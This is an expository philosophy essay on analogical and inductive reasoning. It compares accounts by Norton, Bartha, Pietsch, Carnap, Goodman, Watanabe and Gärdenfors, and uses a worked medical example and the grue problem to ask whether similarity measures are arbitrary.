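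The moon's overall resemblance to the earth makes no difference to this calculation. Norton remarks that Galileo could have used a person's head turning towards a lantern, where the light reaches the tip of the nose first. Only the conclusion that the patches are shadows is uncertain. Galileo suspected that a dense substance surrounded the moon and affected the light, so he had to assume that it didn't produce the bright points by bending the sun's rays.

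A second example shows why one figure for overall similarity would not be enough. In the 1930s physicists modelled the atomic nucleus as a drop of liquid. Surface tension holds a drop together, and a similar effect in the nucleus opposes the electrical repulsion between its protons. According to the model, a nucleus becomes unstable when the square of its number of protons, divided by its total number of particles, reaches about 42.2. Uranium-238 has a value of 92²/238, or 35.6, close enough to the limit to explain why it splits fairly easily. The physicists Blatt and Weisskopf listed the similarities and differences between drops and nuclei, then tested the model's predictions instead of weighing one list against the other. They found that the analogy was good for explaining why nuclei split but poor for predicting their energy levels.

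Norton thinks philosophers can never remove every counterexample by adding conditions to the textbook form. The conclusion of an inductive argument goes beyond its premises, so the reliability of a form of argument depends on the facts where it is used, and every form will fail somewhere. Each added condition also introduces terms that need rules of their own. Hesse, for instance, requires causal relations, but she lists several rival accounts of causation and leaves open which to apply.

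The first of these arguments is less effective against a rule that gives probabilities. If a rule gives success a probability of 0.6 and the operation fails, the failure doesn't show that the rule was wrong. *For Universal Rules, Against Induction* (2022) also objects that Norton's local inferences, if they are any good, must themselves involve general principles, which need support. Galileo did rely on a general principle, that light travels in straight lines. But that is a principle of optics, so the objection doesn't require a general measure of similarity. Norton, like Mary's physician, still has to explain how people come to know which facts are relevant.

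### Bartha's articulation model

Paul Bartha's articulation model (2010) keeps some general rules. Anyone who argues from analogy must first state the prior association, which is the connection in the reference case between the shared properties and the inferred one. This connection may be a causal relation, an explanation, a statistical correlation or a mathematical proof. It must also be one that could extend to the target case.

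Bartha (2020), in *Norton's material theory of analogy*, illustrates the model with rectangles and boxes. Of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area. This suggests that of all boxes whose edges have a given total length, the cube has the largest volume. The prior association is the proof for rectangles. If the sides are x and y, a fixed perimeter makes x + y a constant c, so the area is x(c − x). Its rate of change is c − 2x, which is zero when x = c/2, where the sides are equal.

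The critical features are the ones the proof uses: the formulas for area and perimeter, the fixed perimeter and the method for finding a maximum. Boxes have counterparts for all of these. Bartha's test requires that the target case share at least one critical feature and not be known to lack any. The conjecture about cubes passes, so it is plausible in the sense of being worth investigating.

To justify the test, Bartha imagines somebody who knows only as much about rectangles as we know about boxes. This person should take the square seriously as a possible answer, because they might later find a proof. We are in the same position with boxes, so we should take the cube seriously. The argument reasonably supports this modest conclusion. But the test is easy to pass because it requires only one shared critical feature, and the less people know about the target case, the less likely they are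 to know that it lacks a critical feature.

Bartha agrees with Norton that there is no universal logic of analogy, but objects that Norton's theory covers too few cases. Nobody working on the boxes needs to know a general theorem covering both two and three dimensions. Anyone who had such a theorem could derive the result for boxes directly, without the rectangles. Some nineteenth-century physicists thought that atoms might emit light much as tuning forks emit sound, so they looked for whole-number ratios between the frequencies of the light from hydrogen. They had no independent evidence that atoms behave like tuning forks, since this was what the analogy suggested. The idea turned out to be wrong, but it was worth testing. Bartha argues that, on Norton's theory, the physicists had no justification for it.

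He adds that Norton gives no method for finding the fact of analogy, and so shouldn't criticise other accounts for leaving something to judgement. But the two accounts partly serve different purposes. Norton describes what makes an analogy trustworthy, while Bartha describes how to choose which analogies to investigate before anyone knows whether they are trustworthy.

### Pietsch's test for irrelevant differences

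Pietsch thinks the dispute has confused two kinds of analogy. James Clerk Maxwell used the theory of heat as a model for electricity because he wanted concepts and equations, and physicists judge such an analogy by how fruitful it is. Researchers who test a drug on mice want to predict whether it will work in people. Pietsch proposes that a predictive inference of this kind is valid if and only if the differences between the two cases are causally irrelevant to the outcome, given everything the cases have in common.

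He means the differences taken together, because two of them may cancel each other out. A stone falls more slowly on the moon than on the earth, but not if the laboratory on the moon accelerates upwards by the right amount.

Irrelevance also has a definition. If a light stays on after somebody turns off a switch, and nothing else that could affect the light has changed, the switch is irrelevant to the light in that setting. The definition is harder to apply when the physician wants to predict Mary's outcome from a successful operation on a patient with normal blood pressure. To show directly that the difference in pressure is irrelevant, the physician would need a successful operation on someone with high pressure who otherwise matched Mary in every relevant way, and would then no longer need the first patient's result. The definition also assumes that people can already tell when nothing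 else relevant has changed. Pietsch's account is most useful when people know what is irrelevant from other sources, such as experiments on how the drug or the operation works.

### Certainty, probability or plausibility

Some local facts give exact quantities. In one of Norton's examples, engineers want to know how fast a gas flowing through a pipe loses heat to the walls, which is hard to measure. Friction is easier to measure, and in turbulent flow the same eddies carry both heat and momentum to the walls. This suggests the equation

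St = f/8

where f measures friction and St measures heat transfer. If f is 0.02, St is 0.0025. Measurements show that the equation is roughly right for gases in turbulent flow and wrong for liquids. The analogy therefore gives a number, and experiments rather than a theory of similarity show where to trust it.

Facts can also make a prediction certain. The computer scientists Todd Davies and Stuart Russell studied determination rules, which state that certain properties fix another. If a used car's make, age, mileage, condition, colour and accident history fix its value to a particular buyer, two cars that match in all of these have the same value. The rule alone doesn't supply that value, so one car's value must already be known. If the rule is only probable, say 0.9 given all the evidence, the probability that the second car has the same value is at least 0.9. No such rule links Mary's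 recorded properties to her outcome, because the earlier patients who matched her in sex, age group and blood pressure did not all have the same outcome.

For cases like hers, Pietsch identifies three sources of uncertainty: whether the known differences matter, whether there are unknown differences that do, and whether the outcome depends partly on chance. Suppose an earlier patient's operation succeeded. The physician gives a probability of 0.9 that the difference in blood pressure is irrelevant, and 0.8 that Mary's blood clots as well as the earlier patient's did, which does matter. If the two are independent, there is a 0.72 probability that Mary is like the earlier patient in every way that counts. Suppose such patients have a 95 per cent chance of success, and that Mary's chance is 50 per cent if she isn't like them. Her probability of success is then

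0.72 × 0.95 + 0.28 × 0.5 = 0.82

The causal account determines which probabilities are needed, but not their values. Pietsch wants these probabilities to be objective, but he rejects the frequency interpretation because he associates it with counting instances. He leaves open which interpretation is right.

Bartha can sometimes compare analogies, since one is better if the prior association is stronger, the shared features are more extensive or several reference cases agree. Otherwise he aims only at plausibility in his modest sense, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns is hard to translate into a probability. Plausibility is enough for a mathematician choosing a conjecture to work on, but Mary already knows that success is a serious possibility and has to decide whether it is likely enough.

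Norton allows probabilities only where the facts support them, as with physical chances. If the evidence supports neither a hypothesis nor its negation, he wants to give both a low value, but their probabilities must add up to 1. Shafer's belief functions avoid this problem because they can give 0 to both.

### Local facts as parameters

A defender of formal rules can accept most of this and reply that local facts set the parameters of those rules. One of Norton's own examples illustrates this reply. In 1903 Marie Curie had prepared only a few tenths of a gram of radium chloride, but she stated without qualification that its crystals look like those of barium chloride. Other scientists accepted this as true of radium chloride in general. Nobody would have concluded from the same samples that all radium chloride is in Paris. Norton explains the difference by the fact that each substance generally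 belongs to only one of the six crystal systems, or basic types of symmetry.

Carnap's rule seems to miss this. With six attributes and λ = 6, as on c*, one sample gives a probability of only 2/7, or 0.29, that the next sample belongs to the same system. But λ need not be 6. Suppose chemists had compared many pairs of samples, each pair from a single substance, and found that 95 per cent of the pairs matched. If no system is more common than another, λ should satisfy

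(1 + λ/6) / (1 + λ) = 0.95

which gives λ = 0.064. One sample of a new substance then gives a 0.95 probability that the next will match. For location, pairs of samples from one substance might match no more often than any other pairs. In that case λ should be very large, and finding one sample in Paris would hardly affect the prediction for the next. The same formula therefore gives Curie's confidence about crystals and her lack of it about cities.

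This is a good reply. The formula can also combine conflicting records, which the fact about crystals can't do alone. Maher's mixture, for instance, used the records for both normal and high blood pressure to give Mary a single probability. Knowing that blood pressure might matter would not have been enough to calculate it.

But local facts have to determine the formula as well as its parameters. Under Carnap's rule, the order of the samples makes no difference, which is reasonable for crystals but not for a surgeon who is still learning. No value of λ corrects this, so the physician needs to know something about the surgeon before choosing a formula. Norton can accept formulas chosen this way, since he allows that a sufficiently broad fact may justify a whole mathematical calculus within a limited domain.

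Setting the parameters can also require a further analogy. The chemists' figure of 95 per cent came from other substances, and applying it to radium chloride assumes that radium chloride is like them. A century of research on crystals gave Curie good reason to assume this. Mary's physician might set β in Huttegger's rule by checking how closely results for high and normal blood pressure agree in other operations, but would then have to judge whether those operations are enough like hers.

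## The objection that every similarity measure is arbitrary

To judge whether other operations are enough like Mary's, the physician has to decide which similarities count, and that choice can greatly change the answer. Suppose the records contain only three patients. Mary is over sixty and has high blood pressure.

| Patient | Age | Blood pressure | Outcome | Similarity, first physician | Similarity, second physician |
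|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | over sixty | normal | success | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| B | under sixty | normal | failure | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| C | under sixty | high | failure | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The first physician thinks age matters most, so A is the patient most like Mary. The similarity-weighted average gives her a probability of 0.9/1.5, or 0.6. The second physician thinks what matters most is whether a patient's pressure is usual for their age, meaning high over sixty and normal under sixty. Mary's and B's are both usual in this sense, so Mary's probability is 0.3/1.5, or 0.2. With other positive similarities, the same records of the same three patients could give any probability between 0 and 1.

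Some philosophers conclude that similarity can't justify a probability, because whoever chooses the measure has already chosen the answer.

### Likeness in some respect or other

Goodman (1972), in *Seven Strictures on Similarity*, argues that calling two things similar means nothing definite until someone says in what respect. At an airport check-in, a spectator may compare bags by shape and colour, the pilot by weight, and the passengers by owner and destination. Goodman also imagines three glasses containing water, hydrochloric acid, and water with red dye. The first two look most alike, but a thirsty person should group the plain water with the dyed water.

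Motion is also relative, and people complete a statement about motion by naming a frame of reference. But Goodman thinks that completing a statement about similarity makes the word "similar" unnecessary. Once the physician explains that Mary and A are similar in being over sixty, the word adds nothing to the fact that both are over sixty. Goodman calls "is similar to" little more than "a blank to be filled".

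He applies the same argument to prediction. Whatever happens, the future will be like the past in some way. Suppose measurements at x = 1, 2 and 3 gave the values 1, 2 and 3. A value of 4 at x = 4 would be like the earlier ones in lying on the line y = x. But a value of 10 would also be like them, because all four points would lie on the curve

y = x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)

Multiplying the product by a suitable constant makes the curve pass through any other value at x = 4. Goodman suspects that people get their standards of similarity from their practice of prediction, and not the other way round.

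Goodman is right that "similar" is superfluous when there is only one yes-or-no respect. With several respects, or differences of degree, a similarity function specifies how much each one counts, which a list of shared properties doesn't. Goodman replies that importance is too "volatile", since it changes with every shift of context and interest. But the purpose of a comparison can determine what is important, as it did for the leather and colour of bindings. The pilot cares about a bag's weight because it affects how the plane flies.

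### Grue and the choice of vocabulary

Goodman's "grue", which combines colour with time, creates a problem for rules like Carnap's that depend on a language. *Gruesome predictions* (Neth 2026) works through the problem for two emeralds, each either green or blue. Here an emerald is grue if it is examined first and green, or examined second and blue, and "bleen" otherwise. One person follows the method of c* and gives equal weight to the three possible frequencies of green and blue: both green, both blue, or one of each. Another does the same with grue and bleen.

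| First emerald, second emerald | Probability, using green and blue | Probability, using grue and bleen |
|---|---|---|
| Green, green | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Green, blue | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Blue, green | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Blue, blue | 1/3 | 1/6 |

If the first emerald is green, the two people apply the same rule to the same evidence, but the first person gives a probability of 2/3 that the second emerald is green too, and the other gives 1/3.

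The definition of "grue" mentions the order of examination, but that doesn't stop grue from being a proper colour, because "green" also has to be defined by order if the definition uses grue and bleen. Somebody who had grown up with those two words would have to define "green" as "grue if examined first and bleen if examined second".

Exchangeability doesn't settle the matter either. Suppose the first of three emeralds is grue if it is green, and the later two are grue if they are blue. The grue speaker then gives a probability of 1/4 to green-blue-blue, in which all three are grue, but only 1/12 to blue-blue-green. Anyone who thinks the order of the colours is irrelevant will object, but the grue speaker can insist that the order of grue and bleen is irrelevant, and the usual method fails that test. Giving every series the same probability passes both tests but rules out learning from experience.

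Neth suggests a reason for preferring green to grue that doesn't depend on which language people speak. If somebody picks emeralds at random, and the stones' colours don't depend on when anyone looks at them, the order of the colours shouldn't matter. This is a good reason, but it comes from beliefs about emeralds and sampling. Neth also allows that predictions about grue may seem odd only because the word is unfamiliar.

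### The ugly duckling theorem

Satosi Watanabe, who worked on pattern recognition, proved that if every predicate counts equally, any two different things are as similar as any other two. He called this the ugly duckling theorem, after Hans Christian Andersen's story, because it implies that an ugly duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other. Blumson's *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* gives a general proof. The case of four Q-predicates is enough to show how the proof works.

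Two ages and two levels of blood pressure give four Q-predicates, and Mary, A, B and C have one each. Every predicate in this language covers some selection of these Q-predicates. "Over sixty" covers two, and "over sixty or normal pressure" covers three. Each Q-predicate is either in the selection or out of it, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 predicates, including one true of everyone and one true of nobody.

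A predicate that is true of both Mary and A must include both of their Q-predicates. It can include or omit each of the other two, which leaves 2 × 2 = 4 possibilities. By the same reasoning, any pair with different Q-predicates shares exactly 4 of the 16 predicates.

| Mary and A | Mary and B | Mary and C |
|---|---|---|
| over sixty | pressure usual for age | high pressure |
| over sixty or normal pressure | over sixty or normal pressure | over sixty or high pressure |
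| over sixty or high pressure | under sixty or high pressure | under sixty or high pressure |
| true of everyone | true of everyone | true of everyone |

Another four predicates are true of Mary but not of A, and four are true of A but not of Mary. Mary and A therefore share 4 of the 12 predicates that apply to at least one of them, as does every other pair. With n Q-predicates, each pair shares 2^(n − 2) of the 2^n predicates. Goodman got almost the same figures by counting the classes to which things belong. In a universe of three things, any two belong together to exactly two classes.

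Logic does not support the intuition that "over sixty" is a real property and "over sixty with high pressure, or under sixty with normal pressure" isn't. A physician who called the second property "usual for age", and took it and "high pressure" as basic terms, would have to define "over sixty" as "high and usual, or normal and unusual". In those terms, Mary shares one basic property with B and none with A, the reverse of the result when the basic terms are age and pressure.

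The same problem affects methods less crude than counting every predicate. Hill and Paris measured distance by the number of basic properties in which two cases differ, and that number depends on which properties are basic. Keynes's cautious ranking, which puts one case ahead of another only if it shares everything the other shares and something more, also depends on which properties are basic. Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological Relativity*, treats grue and the ugly duckling as examples of the same dependence on language and proves a general theorem that covers both.

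### Natural properties and natural kinds

The obvious reply, counting only genuine properties, is hard to carry out. Blumson points out that leaving out predicates that are true of nothing makes no difference, because no pair shares them. If only the Q-predicates count as properties, any two patients who satisfy different Q-predicates have no properties in common.

The philosopher David Armstrong accepted combinations such as "over sixty with high pressure" as properties, but not alternatives such as "over sixty or high pressure". Blumson, following John Bacon, shows that this leaves each thing with at most one property. Suppose that being over sixty and having high pressure are both properties, and Mary has both. Then being over sixty with high pressure is a third property. But "over sixty" is logically equivalent to "over sixty, or over sixty with high pressure", which joins two different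 properties with "or". Armstrong's rule therefore excludes being over sixty, which we supposed was a property.

Blumson prefers to keep every predicate and give more weight to the natural or important ones. A predicate may never gain weight when it becomes less specific. For example, the weights could be 1 for each Q-predicate, 0.9 for each age group and each level of pressure, and 0.5 for having a pressure that is usual or unusual for one's age. Predicates that cover three Q-predicates could get 0.1, and the one that is true of everyone could get 0. Mary's similarity, measured by the weighted share of predicates in common, is then 0.18 to A and 0.11 to B. If the age groups get 0.5 instead and usual and unusual pressure get 0.9, her similarity is 0.11 to A and 0.18 to B. Both sets of weights satisfy Blumson's logical conditions, so the two physicians still disagree.

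W. V. Quine turned to biology and the history of science to explain what separates natural groupings from unnatural ones. In a passage reproduced in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), he describes our sense of similarity as something we inherit as animals. If it matches nature's regularities well enough for simple predictions to be reasonably successful, it is presumably a product of natural selection. People's standards of similarity change as they grow up, and scientific theories eventually replace the standards they were born with. For example, a whale looks like a large fish, but zoologists group it with cows, and from that grouping one can correctly predict that it breathes air and suckles its young.

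Quine's account explains why people find green natural and grue bizarre, but it assumes that the regularities which helped our ancestors will continue. Natural selection can't justify that assumption, because if the date in the definition of grue is still in the future, animals that expected things to stay grue would have behaved exactly like animals that expected them to stay green. Quine could answer that he is using science to explain why people predict as they do, and that science needs no proof from outside. That is fair, but it helps less with blood pressure than with colours. Our ancestors didn't survive by predicting the results of operations, so Mary's physician has to rely on medical theory. Mary also belongs to many kinds that medicine recognises, and the fact that they are all natural doesn't determine how much each should count.

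### Natural regions

In Gärdenfors's theory, a natural property is a convex region of a conceptual space, which means that everything between any two points in the region is also in the region. Blood pressure from 130 to 150 is a convex region, but "below 100 or above 180" is not. Grue isn't convex either, in a space with colour on one axis and date of examination on the other. A green emerald examined long before the critical date and a blue one examined just after it are both grue, but the straight line between them passes through blue emeralds examined just before that date, which aren't grue.

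Gärdenfors explains where the regions come from by assuming that each property has a most typical example, or prototype. Everything else falls in the region of the nearest prototype. If 120 is typical of normal pressure and 160 of high pressure, the boundary lies at 140. With ordinary straight-line distances, regions formed this way are always convex.

The ugly duckling theorem doesn't apply directly to this approach, which measures similarity by distance rather than by counting shared predicates. Blumson argues in *Two Conceptions of Similarity* that the two measures are logically independent. But the approach still needs a reason to prefer one set of axes over another. A grue speaker could choose a colour axis that shifts at the critical date, and on that axis grue would be convex and green would not. Gärdenfors can reply that human perception gives colour its axes, but Goodman had doubts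 even about simple perceptual scales. In frequency, middle C is closer to the D beside it than to the C an octave higher, but it isn't obvious which of the two it resembles more.

Even if everyone agrees on the axes, the physicians still need a way to weight them against each other. Gärdenfors's criterion can't determine how many years of age count for as much as ten points of blood pressure, because stretching one axis of a space leaves every convex region convex. Yet stretching the age axis can change which patient is closest to Mary. Gärdenfors lets the importance of each axis vary with the context, which is realistic, but somebody then has to judge what the context requires. His criterion handles grue well but doesn't settle the choice between 0.6 and 0.2.

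### Similarity learned from the records

Gilboa and colleagues would let past outcomes determine the weights, which fits Goodman's suspicion that standards of similarity come from the practice of prediction. They claim the result is objective in the same sense as classical statistics. Mary still needs a statistician to choose the form of the similarity function and the measure of fit, but she doesn't have to rely on a physician's opinion.

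The measure of fit can noticeably change the probability. In the earlier example of two groups of ten patients, with success rates of 20 and 80 per cent, minimising the squared error gave a similarity of 0.052 and a probability of 0.23 for Mary. A statistician could just as reasonably predict each outcome from the others and choose the similarity that maximises the product of the probabilities assigned to the actual outcomes. The similarity is then 0.147, and Mary's probability is 0.28. This particular choice matters less as the records grow. If each group had 1,000 patients with the same success rates, both methods would give Mary a probability of 0.20.

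Other choices do not fade in this way. If nobody recorded which surgeon operated, no amount of fitting can reveal that the surgeon matters. The pattern-recognition website 37steps argues more generally that any set of features is already a bias, so somebody needs a good idea of which to choose. The method also can't distinguish green from a version of grue whose date is still to come, because the two fit every past observation equally well.

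### Similarity as an assumption or a tool

De Finetti's followers accept that people choose their similarity measures, and ask them to state their choices. On Huttegger's account of this view, a predictive rule is justified only relative to its assumptions. People who accept the assumptions should use the rule, and people who use it while denying them are inconsistent, but there is no deeper set of assumptions that every rational person must share. Huttegger expects several logics of analogy to be legitimate. When eight of ten patients with normal pressure had recovered fully, his rule with β = 0.5 gave Mary a probability of 0.625. With β = 0.1 it would give (0.8 + 1)/(1 + 3), or 0.45, and a physician could consistently use either value.

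The charge of arbitrariness does little to weaken a view that allows more than one answer. The drawback of such a view is that two consistent physicians can give Mary different advice, and consistency alone doesn't show that either of them, or the grue speaker, is wrong. Still, stating an assumption makes it easier to criticise. For example, a lasting gap between the two groups counted against β = 0.5.

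Carnap treated the vocabulary as a practical choice. He wrote in 1950 that a degree of confirmation depends on the language as well as the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, for Carnap, grue raises the question of which framework to adopt, such as whether its basic predicates may mix colour with position in time. He didn't think anyone could prove that induction must succeed, but he wanted reasons to think that one method was more promising than another for a given purpose.

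He also recognised that no method does best in every possible world. For four balls drawn from an urn, c* gives four blacks in a row a probability of 1/5, while treating all sixteen possible series as equally likely gives 1/16. For black-white-black-white, c* gives 1/30 and the other method still gives 1/16. So c* does better if the urn is uniform and worse if the colours alternate, and anyone who recommends it as the more useful method is assuming something about the urn. Past success may support that assumption, but only for someone who already expects the future to resemble the past in the relevant way.

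### Arbitrary or just not determined by logic

A choice is arbitrary if there is no better reason for it than for its rivals. Goodman and Watanabe showed that logic doesn't determine which similarities count. It doesn't follow that the choice is arbitrary, because neither of them showed that observation and scientific theory provide no reasons for it. Logic doesn't determine the boiling point of alcohol either, but nobody calls the accepted figure arbitrary, because people measured it.

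Their arguments do refute the idea of an overall likeness independent of any question or vocabulary. Mill's rule depended on this idea, since the proportion of known properties two things share changes with what one counts as a property. The arguments also refute any claim that logic alone can give Mary a probability. In pure inductive logic, "over sixty" and "usual for age" are equally acceptable as basic symbols, so the physician has to choose between them before applying any principle about distance.

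Quine, Gärdenfors, and Gilboa and colleagues all give reasons for preferring some similarity measures to others, so the objection does not refute their accounts. It does limit them, because those reasons depend on facts about people, perception or past operations. Norton can welcome the objection, because he already thinks that only such facts make a likeness relevant.

### Testing one measure against another

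The two physicians who gave Mary 0.6 and 0.2 can find out which of them was closer by writing down their figures and waiting for more patients who are over sixty with high pressure. Such patients have the same Q-predicate as Mary in either physician's vocabulary, so the physicians will agree on whom to include in the test. If the next ten operations are independent and six succeed, that result is about 46 times (3⁶/2⁴) as probable if the chance of success is 0.6 as it is if the chance is 0.2. This is strong evidence for the first physician's figure over the second's, although the result would fit 0.5 or 0.7 nearly as well.

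Once the hospital has many patients who match Mary, however, it hardly needs a similarity measure for her. The measure is most useful when there are no matches. The physicians could then hide the outcomes of some other group, use each measure to predict them from the remaining patients, and compare the predictions with what happened. If age predicts better than usual pressure in group after group, the physicians have a reason to rely on age for Mary too, though they would still be assuming that her group is not an exception.

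A similarity measure should not be chosen to fit the cases used to test it. Goodman's curve and the straight line both pass through the first three points, so only a fourth measurement can decide between their predictions of 10 and 4. Similarly, once the date in the definition of grue has passed, a single newly examined green emerald refutes the claim that all emeralds are grue. Someone can then define another grue with a later date, and observation can refute each such claim in turn but never all of them at once. People who dismiss these claims in advance are relying on the belief that a date alone makes no difference to an emerald's colour.
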